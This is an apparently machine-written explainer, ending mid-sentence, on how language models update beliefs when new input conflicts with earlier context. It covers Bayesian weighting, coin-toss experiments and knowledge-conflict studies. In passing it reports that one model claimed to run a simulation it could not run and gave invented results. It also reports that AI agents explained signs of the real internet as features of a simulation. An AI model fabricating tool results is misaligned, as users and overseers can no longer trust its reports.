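# How language models weigh inputs that conflict with their established context

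## What it means to give an input too little weight

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. It answers questions, summarises documents or operates software by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. Everything it receives during a task accumulates into one long document, and the model interprets each new piece in light of what came before. This is usually what makes it useful, but when the earlier text strongly supports one conclusion, a later piece that supports a different one may affect the model's output less than it should.

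Suppose an employee pastes forty pages of minutes and emails into a chat assistant and asks for a checklist with dates for an office move. Every mention of the move puts it on 14 March until page 39, where the building manager writes, "because of the lift inspection we are now looking at the 21st." The assistant returns a checklist for 14 March. The pages supporting 14 March are the established context, and the manager's sentence is the conflicting input. The assistant may have given that sentence too little weight, but the checklist alone doesn't show that it did.

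### How a model takes in text

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. At 500 words a page, the forty pages of office correspondence come to roughly 27,000 tokens. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists models with windows of up to a million tokens. The correspondence fits many times over, so lack of room cannot explain the checklist.

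For each token, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum. Each layer adds one contribution from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own state. At the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

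A token's state can draw on another token's state only through attention. In every layer, each attention head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A token on page 3 therefore gets its state only from pages 1 to 3. As Ding (2026) points out in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, that state stays in the context unchanged even if later text overturns it. Only tokens from the manager's sentence onwards can combine the new date with the old one, and only the last position can draw on the whole text.

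Words like "read" and "believe" are shorthand here. A model has read an input when it uses the hidden states it computed for that input to process later tokens. It believes a claim to the degree that its states and output probabilities favour that claim.

### Three kinds of conflict

An input can conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model stored in its parameters during training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final, which has Argentina stored as world champions. A user who adds Spain's victory to the prompt wants the model to follow the prompt, but the same user wants it to keep its stored answer when an attacker has planted a falsehood in the text. In the paper's experiments, 31 models received a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then a question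 about the capital. On average, they gave the stored answer about 30% of the time. Rewording the question changed that share by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, which makes it hard to assign a model a single weight for its context. Several small models that accepted a false author for a book seemed to defer to the prompt, but they had no stored answer to give up, since they could not name the real author even without the false statement.

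Instructions do not fully stop a model from using the knowledge stored in its parameters. In *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told three models of about seven billion parameters each to answer only from a supplied passage. Accuracy fell when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge, and fell further when the contradiction was absurd. In one example, about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction was that the planet's gravity caused them, and the absurd one was that a dance party did.

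Passages in the context can also contradict one another. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases. When the conflict was between chains of reasoning, the best model found the right answer 44.3% of the time. Order also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people or things that share a name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to the summary, compared with about a third if the split had been even.

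*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls these context–memory conflict and inter-context conflict, and adds a third type, contradictions within the parametric knowledge itself. Later papers routinely adopt this taxonomy, but it has no separate category for the office move. By page 39, the model has processed everything so far on the understanding that the move is on the 14th, and in a longer task it might already have written half the checklist. The new input therefore conflicts with a reading the model has formed, rather than with a stored fact or just with another document. This kind of conflict is the main interest here, and a single sentence can produce it. In Ding's example, *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the deer first looks like the thing hunted, and the verb *ran* then shows that it is the subject of a new clause. The model computed its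 internal states for *the deer* before it reached that correction. Ding found something similar when a later sentence corrects a plain statement. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn value continued to bias later predictions towards itself.

The boundaries between these conflicts are not sharp. A model that favors the document listed first may well be keeping to an interpretation it formed from that document, and a stored fact can become established context once the model writes it down. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed models a sentence that contradicted a fact about, say, a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when it came alone, and 85.1% of the time when the model's own answer was already in the conversation. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since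 the prompt after the model's answer also announced that a new source disagreed. More importantly, the contradicting sentences were made up, so a model that resisted them more often was right more often.

### When a small weight is the right weight

Underweighting means moving less on an input than an ideal observer with the same information would, so nobody can claim it without first working out how far the ideal observer would move. The usual ideal observer follows Bayes' rule. For two rival readings A and B and a new input E, the rule in odds form is

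$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

where every probability also takes the earlier context as given. The odds after the input equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the input is if A is true than if B is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each piece of evidence then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the starting point, which is the form that *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses for a task about drawing chips from urns. A model underweights an input when its log-odds shift by less than the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

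Suppose an input is ten times more probable if the established reading is wrong. An observer who began at even odds should drop to about 9% confidence in that reading, while one who began at 99.9% should drop only to 99.0% and give the same answer as before. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of underweighting, and much of the work of detecting underweighting is estimating the probabilities behind the answer.

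It is often right to ignore the one input that disagrees with the rest. Suppose 101 departments each fill in a form with the date of the move. Each form has a one in a hundred chance of an error, and an error always turns the 14th into the 24th or the reverse. A hundred forms read "14" and one reads "24". Starting from even odds, each "14" multiplies the odds in favour of the 14th by 99, and the one "24" divides them by 99. The final odds are 99^99 to 1 in favour of the 14th, so any sensible reader treats the odd form as a typo.

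That calculation depends on the forms being independent. If a clerk copied the hundred forms that read "14" from one sheet, they count as a single form. Its factor of 99 then cancels the factor of 99 on the other side, and the two dates are equally likely.

The manager's email is different again because the date may have changed after the earlier pages were written. Those pages would show "14 March" either way, so their likelihood ratio on whether the date changed is about one, however many there are. The odds depend instead on how often such moves are postponed, say one time in twenty, and how likely the manager is to write that sentence in each case. If that probability is 95% when the date has changed and 0.1% when it hasn't, the odds are about 50 to 1 for the 21st. So a hundred lines against one can justify near-certainty in either direction, depending on where the lines came from. A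 model that only counts lines will do well on the forms and badly on the email. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports roughly this habit, finding that models that answer from retrieved documents lean towards the evidence that appears more often.

Real correspondence doesn't come with likelihood ratios attached, so experimenters build inputs for which they can calculate one. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-choice questions together with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, it names a given option with probability *r* when that option is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 when it is not. The log-odds of the hinted option should then shift by

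$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The correct shift is zero at 25% accuracy, where the predictor is guessing, and negative below that. It grows by 5.89 as the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, but the measured shift grew by only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved towards the hint when the predictor was at chance, and even when its stated accuracy was zero. They barely responded to the source's reliability, and this insensitivity can also lead them to give an unreliable source too much weight.

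Some other designs, such as the one in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), use coin tosses, whose evidential value anyone can compute. Others check consistency, which doesn't require a known likelihood ratio. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moves one item of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical list, because rearranging a fixed body of evidence should not materially change the conclusion. This principle holds for a list of findings, but it would not hold for the office emails, where coming later is itself informative.

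### Four things that look alike from outside

Assuming the checklist should have included 21 March, at least four different things could have gone wrong inside the assistant. Each requires different evidence to identify and a different repair.

The sentence may be missing from the model's input because the surrounding software shortened the context. Anthropic, for example, offers developers a function that replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, and another that clears old tool results. More commonly, the sentence is present and has its hidden states, but they contribute almost nothing to the answer. Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows. This failure doesn't depend on contradiction. The model could just as easily miss a harmless detail on page 39, such as the manager's phone number, so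 asking for one is an easy way to test for the problem.

Alternatively, the model may have read the sentence and judged it unreliable, as it should with the stray form. A small update can then be correct, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may have a fair estimate and fail to apply it when it updates. The models' own reliability scores for sources correlated at 0.41 with the reference ratings, so misjudgement was at least part of the problem. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at using the reliability of the source.

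The model may instead have reinterpreted the sentence to fit. "Because of the lift inspection we are now looking at the 21st" can mean that the *inspection* is on the 21st. A model that reads it this way accepts every word the manager wrote and keeps its checklist. In terms of Bayes' rule, the sentence is now about equally probable under both readings, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and gives the model little reason to update. This is harder to catch than disbelief, because the model can quote the sentence accurately and treat the manager as an authority. It is also hard to condemn on principle, since competent readers use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. The fault, if there is one, is that the model accepts too improbable a reinterpretation. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents found signs that they were on the real internet and explained them as features of a simulation.

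Finally, the model may have believed the sentence and not acted on it. The assistant replies "the 21st" when asked directly for the date of the move, but the checklist still has the 14th. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to detect whether a context contains a contradiction. For most types of conflict, the probes scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model resolved between 20% and 28% of the reasoning conflicts correctly, so information about the conflict was evidently present in the states but did not lead to correct answers. Still, detecting a contradiction doesn't show that the model knows which side is right, and the model may never use the information that a classifier can extract. Recovering the correct date from the model as it writes the wrong one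 would be stronger evidence of belief without action.

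## Measuring how much a new input counts

An assistant may answer "14 March" whether it is nearly certain of the date or would change its answer after reading one more sentence. Coin tosses show the same problem. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. If that toss comes up heads, the first person should raise their estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

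In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues measure this difference. They separate the content of a belief, which is what the model predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. Psychologists had already made a similar distinction for human judgement. A single answer is enough to show the content, but to find the weight, the researchers have to give the model more evidence and see how much its prediction changes.

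### Setting old tosses against new ones

The researchers describe a coin to the model and report some earlier tosses, of which a share π came up heads. They append *m* new tosses with a share κ of heads and ask for a prediction. After doing this for many combinations of old and new shares, they fit the predictions with a linear regression:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

The slope *a* is how strongly the old tosses still show in the final prediction, *S* is how strongly the new ones do, and *c* is a constant. The weight of the old belief is then

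$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer who starts with no opinion about the coin, treating every bias as equally likely (a uniform prior), predicts heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, that becomes

$$p_{\text{post}} = \frac{1 + 64\pi + 16\kappa}{82}$$

So *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, *S* is 16/82, or about 0.20, and *w* is 16 × 64/16 = 64. The old belief has exactly the same weight as the 64 tosses it is based on. If 48 of those tosses were heads, this observer initially predicts a 74% chance of heads. After 16 new tosses, the prediction falls to 65% if four were heads and stays at 74% if twelve were.

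A weight above 64 means that the model gives new tosses too little influence relative to old ones. At 128, each new toss counts half as much as it should. A weight below 64 means that the model gives new tosses too much influence, and at 32 each one counts twice as much as it should.

Because *w* is a ratio, it doesn't change when a model shrinks both slopes by the same factor. This is useful because some models report every probability too close to 50%, but it also means *w* can miss underweighting in the plain sense of moving too little. If both of a model's slopes are half the ideal observer's, its weight is still a perfect 64, yet its answer moves only half as far on the new tosses as the ideal observer's. The weight measures the relative influence of old and new evidence, so *S* has to be read alongside it.

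### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model received the old tosses either as a record, which listed every H and T in order, or as a summary, which gave only the totals. If a coin's bias is fixed, the order of the tosses carries no information about it, so an ideal observer draws the same conclusion from both. The new evidence was usually sixteen tosses, with either 25% or 75% heads. The researchers asked for an estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and as the percentage chance of heads on the next one. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

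The table gives the weight of 64 old tosses, which should be 64 everywhere. A dash means too few of the model's answers were readable.

| Model (billions of parameters in the name) | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
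| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights for readable written-out records all fall between 20 and 53, below the correct value of 64, so these models give new tosses too much weight. The weights for summaries range from 9 to 151, with errors in both directions. The three largest models are no more accurate than the six with up to 32 billion parameters, missing 64 by an average factor of 2.5 compared with 2.1.

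The paper's title comes from a more direct test that needs no regression. The researchers matched records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then appended the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose estimate moved similarly far after both, and only under one of the two questions.

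The three largest models did overreact to the new tosses when they estimated the chance of heads on the next toss from these records and summaries. Their slope on the new tosses was 0.32 to 0.38, against the ideal 0.20. Llama-3.1-8B, asked about the next hundred tosses, nearly ignored the old tosses and the new ones alike. Its estimate differed by about 0.02 between mostly-heads and mostly-tails new evidence, where the ideal difference is 0.10. Calling its belief "loosely held" because its record weight is only 25 would therefore be misleading.

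The amount of old evidence also made surprisingly little difference in the small models. Under the hundred-toss question, Llama-3.1-8B treated a summary of 8 tosses as if it were worth 71, and a summary of 64 as if it were worth 52. The model gave its long record too little weight, but gave a very short summary about nine times the weight it warranted.

The layout of the new tosses also affected how much they counted. In three of the models, the researchers could read the probability of H as the next letter after a record, without asking a question. When sixteen new tosses followed on a separate line, introduced as new observations, the slopes on them were 0.36, 0.71 and 0.76, far above the ideal 0.20. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slopes fell to 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18, so the new tosses had no effect on one model's prediction. The test used only strings of H and T, so it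 is unknown whether a correction in the middle of a long email would also count for less.

A model's estimate can be much harder to change when it comes from a statement about the coin than when it comes from tosses. In one condition, a source with a stated track record reported the probability of heads. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise that figure when asked about the next hundred tosses, but gave it a weight of 54 when asked about the next one. Qwen3-8B gave it a weight of 288 when asked about the next hundred tosses and 10 when asked about the next one. The correct weight depends on how far one trusts the source, but it shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent questions someone asks.

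Other studies also find that models overreact to new inputs more often than they underreact. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) had used a similar coin task, and Li and colleagues note that, for every language model it covered, the best-fitting model of the updates discounted earlier tosses. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a hundred tosses. The small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often moved towards certainty when the ideal prediction was still moderate.

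*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a check that doesn't require knowing the likelihoods. A rational agent cannot expect its next revision to go in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have made that revision. The models failed this check by overreacting, and showed no sign of being entrenched in their prior beliefs. Part of that evidence comes from another language model's reading of the reasoning traces, so it is less exact than the coin results.

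### Counting first, and the newest models

The errors nearly disappear when a model reasons before it answers. When three of the Qwen models answered directly, they gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 17 to 30 and a summary a weight of 16 to 107. When Li and colleagues let the same models write a chain of thought first, both weights were between 58 and 67. In nearly all the reasoning traces, the model wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a single proportion.

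The answer therefore depends on the counting. Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the result in 183 traces, and its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of them. Counting also takes many tokens. After new evidence, the three models' median token use for a record of 64 tosses ranged from 1,926 to 11,149.

Three proprietary models came close to the ideal with little or no visible reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 to 72 and a summary 39 to 49, while Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms between 58 and 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off completely, gave both 66. The answer format does not explain these good results, since the open Qwen3-235B was asked about the next toss in the same format and gave a record 16 and a summary 44. The large errors in the table therefore apply to open-weight models that answer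 immediately, not to language models in general.

### An answer without the evidence behind it

Li and colleagues propose one explanation for all these results: a model estimates the coin's bias afresh each time by attending to the earlier text, rather than keeping a running tally of the evidence. The weight of its belief then depends on what it recovers from that text. A summary gives the total number of flips, but a model that answers directly takes the proportion and may not use the total. A different question can change the weight because it changes what the model recovers from the same text.

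If that is right, removing the old tosses from view should remove their weight, even if the model has already processed them. The researchers tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They let the model compute its hidden states for a record of 64 tosses, then blocked all later tokens from attending to the first 48. The model had computed the states for the last 16 with the first 48 in view, so in principle those states could have carried a tally forward. But the weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and the record's influence on the current prediction fell by about as much, so the model did need to look back at the tosses themselves. Because content and weight fell together, this test can't show whether the model stores weight separately from content.

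In a second group of tests, the researchers tried to insert a belief with no text to support it. They used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's hidden states to push its output one way. They took the difference between the states for mostly-heads and mostly-tails records and added it once, at the end of a record of sixteen tosses. This changed the prediction about as much as a genuine change in the record would have. After sixteen new tosses, however, Llama-3.1-8B retained at most 12% of the inserted difference and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, compared with 42% and 43% for genuine records. A neutral passage of the same length about a town library did not erase the inserted difference, so the new tosses were responsible for the loss.

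Qwen3.8-27B showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers wrote the vector at sixteen positions, the model kept 40% of the inserted difference after the new tosses, compared with 29% for a genuine record, even though an answer with no evidence behind it should have collapsed. Three quarters of this model's layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent state, a running summary carried from token to token. This may let an inserted belief persist, but the comparison included only one such model, so the researchers could not separate the effect of its architecture from that of its other differences.

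They also looked for the weight in the model's hidden states. When they copied the hidden states at the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record, the short record's weight in Qwen3.8-27B stayed at about 2, compared with 21 for the long record. Adding the average difference between the hidden states of long and short records did not raise it either. These results make it unlikely that the model stores its evidence in the last few positions. The model could still keep a tally spread over all the positions of the record, but this would be hard to distinguish from re-reading the record, which consists of attending to those same states.

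The reasoning result fits the account but supports it less than it first appears to. Once the counts are in the text, the model only has to add them, so its success is weak evidence about why the direct answers were wrong.

Before testing the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller models. Predictions about how the question and the form of the evidence set the weight held in five of six tests, while those about the exact pattern held in only three of the eight tests that could be evaluated. The broad finding that weight depends on wording and format is therefore solid. The account of missing tallies fits the two models with 8 billion parameters well but is unproven for the rest.

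### Older measures of how far a context moves an answer

Many earlier studies of context–memory conflict only counted how often a model kept its original answer. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a context lowers the probability of the original answer from 95% to 51%. The model still gives that answer, so counting answers would not detect the drop.

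Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, had addressed this by comparing the full distribution of answers. Their persuasion score for a context *c* and a question *q* is

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_{a} p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

where the sum runs over possible answers *a*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the context changes nothing. If there are only two possible answers, the drop from 95% to 51% scores about 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Averaging the score over many contexts gives the susceptibility of the question:

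$$\chi(q)=\sum_{c} p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Susceptibility equals the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer.

Du and colleagues applied both scores to 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, in six Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real people and places were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open-ended. A low susceptibility score can reflect a strong and justified prior rather than undue resistance to new evidence, because an ideal observer would show the same pattern. For such an observer, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten against the current belief scores 0.39 nats if the observer starts at even odds and 0.014 nats if the observer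 starts at 99.9%.

The finding about familiarity is in some doubt. Liu and colleagues replaced the slow averaging over hundreds of contexts with an approximation that runs about 70 times faster. It measures how sharply the answers respond to small changes in the numerical representation of the question. By this measure, models were as susceptible on well-known subjects as on obscure ones, and large models were as susceptible as small ones. The different result may come from the approximation, though, because the two estimates agree only moderately. For one Llama model, the correlation was 0.51 on open questions and 0.38 on yes–no questions.

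Another gap is direction. A context that moves a model from 50% to 90% on an answer has the same persuasion score as one that moves it from 50% to 10%. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore measure movement towards a chosen target. Their targeted persuasion score is

$$\rho = W\big(p(\cdot\mid q),\sigma\big)-W\big(p(\cdot\mid c,q),\sigma\big)$$

Here σ is the target distribution, and *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is positive when the context brings the answers closer to the target. It also depends on how close they get, so if a film review should push a rating towards 5 stars, moving it to 4 counts for more than moving it to 2.

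Log-odds are the more convenient scale for comparison with Bayes' rule. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* adds up a model's log-odds shifts in decibans, where a likelihood ratio of ten is worth 10 decibans. The two ideal observers above would both score 10. The paper's most responsive model, Qwen3 without reasoning, made the worst forecasts by Brier score (an average of squared errors), so a large total is not a sign of quality.

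All these scores measure a shift that has already happened. Two contexts can shift a model equally far but leave it holding its beliefs much more firmly in one case than in the other. This difference appears only when the model is given more evidence, a step that Li and colleagues added.

### Updating when every probability is known

In one of their tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) examined whether models can follow Bayes' rule when given the likelihoods, which real text does not include.

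They first checked whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. The second cannot happen without the first, so it cannot be more likely. Anyone betting against the model at those prices could guarantee it a loss, which is known as a Dutch book. Across separate chats, such inconsistencies appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. These lower rates are reassuring about consistency, but a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

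The main test used an invented laboratory called ProteinWorld, in which the model had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the exact distributions behind every measurement. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement should have left the leading candidate at 96.7% and the runner-up at 3.3%. Gemma-4-31B, answering without reasoning, correctly ruled out the other two but gave these 64.3% and 35.7%. Its odds for the leading candidate over the runner-up were therefore 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, about a sixth of the correct shift in log-odds. The model clearly underweighted the measurement, even though the task had no conflicting information or long context that could explain the error. With reasoning switched on, it gave the correct probabilities.

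In the full experiment, five open-weight models without reasoning ended up assigning the true protein over 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched that agent. Reasoning also helped in a version of Twenty Questions where the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves, and Gemma-4-31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

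Reasoning was not enough when the probabilities had no exact formula. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, described running one, although it had no means to do so, and reported invented results. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough averages and assigned a probability of exactly zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. Under Bayes' rule, no later input could raise either probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. When the researchers gave the model a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and came within 1.4 percentage points of the correct probability for all four proteins.

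## Experiments in which evidence arrives step by step

In the coin experiments, models that answered immediately usually gave new tosses too much weight. In experiments with rules, documents and games, models have often done the opposite, keeping an answer after reading evidence that should have changed it. Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, have done both, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

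### Rules with exceptions

For *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) wrote a program that generates conversations about invented objects. A conversation might begin with the facts that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The right answer is "yes". Later turns each add a new fact. If one of them is that the Zibber is an exception to the rule, the right answer becomes "no". The made-up names keep the model from relying on parametric knowledge, and the program can work out the right answer after every turn because it created the rules. Models had to reply with just one word, which could be "yes", "no" or "unknown".

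This is called default reasoning. The researchers also tested inheritance reasoning, in which a property passes down through categories and subcategories unless a new fact blocks it. They measured resistance on the turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", as its accuracy after supporting updates minus its accuracy after contradicting ones. The table gives results for six of the ten configurations they tested.

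| Model | Right after supporting update (default) | Right after contradicting update (default) | Gap (default) | Right after contradicting update (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.224 | 25.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 67.5% |
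| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 90.8% |

Sadhu and colleagues read the gap as resistance to contradiction and conclude that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it, is nearly universal in these models. The design can't establish that, because the right answer is still "yes" after a supporting update but not after a contradicting one. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore score a gap of 1 without resisting anything, and so would a model that ignores every update and repeats its last answer. The analysis leaves out the turns that could separate resistance from a bias toward "yes", in which the model has just answered "no" and new evidence supports "yes". On those turns, a model that resists revision would stay at "no", while one biased toward "yes" would switch.

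GPT-5.1 got 71% of the contradicting updates right in the inheritance task, so it doesn't say "yes" to everything. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the greater variety of updates in default reasoning. The instructions may matter as much. The inheritance instructions tell the model to answer "no" when something explicitly blocks the property for the object in question, while the default reasoning instructions only list the three permitted answers. If a model changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" when told that the Zibber is an exception, it has responded to the evidence, but its new answer counts as wrong.

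This could matter for GPT-5-mini in particular. Sadhu and colleagues describe it as still answering "yes" after most contradicting updates. Yet among the default-reasoning cases where the right answer changed between the start and the end, it finished on its original, now wrong, answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. So GPT-5-mini either revises late or often gives some other wrong answer, and neither behavior is much like holding on to a belief.

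After each yes-or-no answer, the researchers also asked whether the update strengthened or weakened the case for "yes". GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the contradicting updates as weakening, so it appeared to recognise the evidence but fail to act on it. When the researchers reversed the two questions for six other models, Gemma-4-31B's success at labelling these updates fell from 97% to 26%, which means that much of the apparent recognition depended on having answered first. The gap itself stayed about the same in Gemma-4-31B and grew in the other five models.

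Other experiments have better controls. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) withdraws a piece of evidence, sometimes leaving enough to support the old answer and sometimes not, so a model can't succeed by always switching or always repeating its answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers added findings about a patient's breathing and tracked how the model's risk estimate rose and fell. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimate further than strong evidence of improvement, whichever way the patient's case eventually went. Researchers who only ever followed bad news with good news could easily have mistaken this asymmetry for attachment to the earlier estimate.

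### Documents and games

Many assistants search for documents and place them in the context before answering. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, simulated this with 1,635 contested yes–no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and about nine web passages for each. When the passages disagreed, models were less likely to abandon the answer they had given without documents if the passage that confirmed it came first. In Llama-3.1-70B, this order raised the chance of keeping the answer by 3.5%. This is a small error, because the order of undated passages shouldn't matter. Since the models first answered without documents, the answers they kept mostly reflect parametric knowledge rather than a reading that the context established.

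Repetition had a larger effect, and it favoured the contradicting evidence. When every passage opposed DeepSeek-R1-8B's answer, the model abandoned that answer on 67.6% of questions if the passages were distinct, and on 76.5% if they were paraphrases of a single passage. All four models showed the same pattern, mistakenly treating restatements of one passage as separate pieces of evidence.

Naphade also reports that larger models move less on new documents, but I'd treat the headline number with suspicion.

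The figure for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.0074, is meant to be the average size of the shift in its probability of "yes", regardless of direction. But it nearly equals the change in the model's average probability, from 0.681 to 0.688, where upward and downward shifts cancel out. The model changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions. A separate fit across ten models does show smaller shifts in larger models, with model size accounting for just under half of the variation.

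Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, offer better evidence of underweighting, because the correct update in their games is known. In the simplest one, the model plays repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types, each with its own fixed probability of choosing action A. If one type chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%, every A should shift the log-odds by

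$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

and this holds in round 15 just as it does in round 2. The researchers used a probe to read the model's belief about the opponent from its hidden states, then compared each round's change with the correct one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the changes started at about the right size and later became too small. The correlation between actual and correct changes also fell, to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a hidden-identity word game, it fell that far by the third turn. The prompts were short, so an overfull context window can't be the cause.

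These measurements pool all the opponent's actions, including those that agree with what the model already believes, so they show a declining response to evidence in general, not a special resistance to contradiction. Part of the decline could come from the probe, which may register little further change once a belief is close to certain. Separately, the model often fails to act on its beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, it would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that the probe decoded.

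### Too much weight on the new input

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. Five frontier models chose experiments in rounds, such as which solvent and temperature to try in a reaction, and the results were added to the prompt after each round. A second language model read the reasoning traces and estimated how likely each model thought each option was to be part of the best combination.

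To test whether the models' revisions were predictable, the researchers regressed the change in each belief on its current value:

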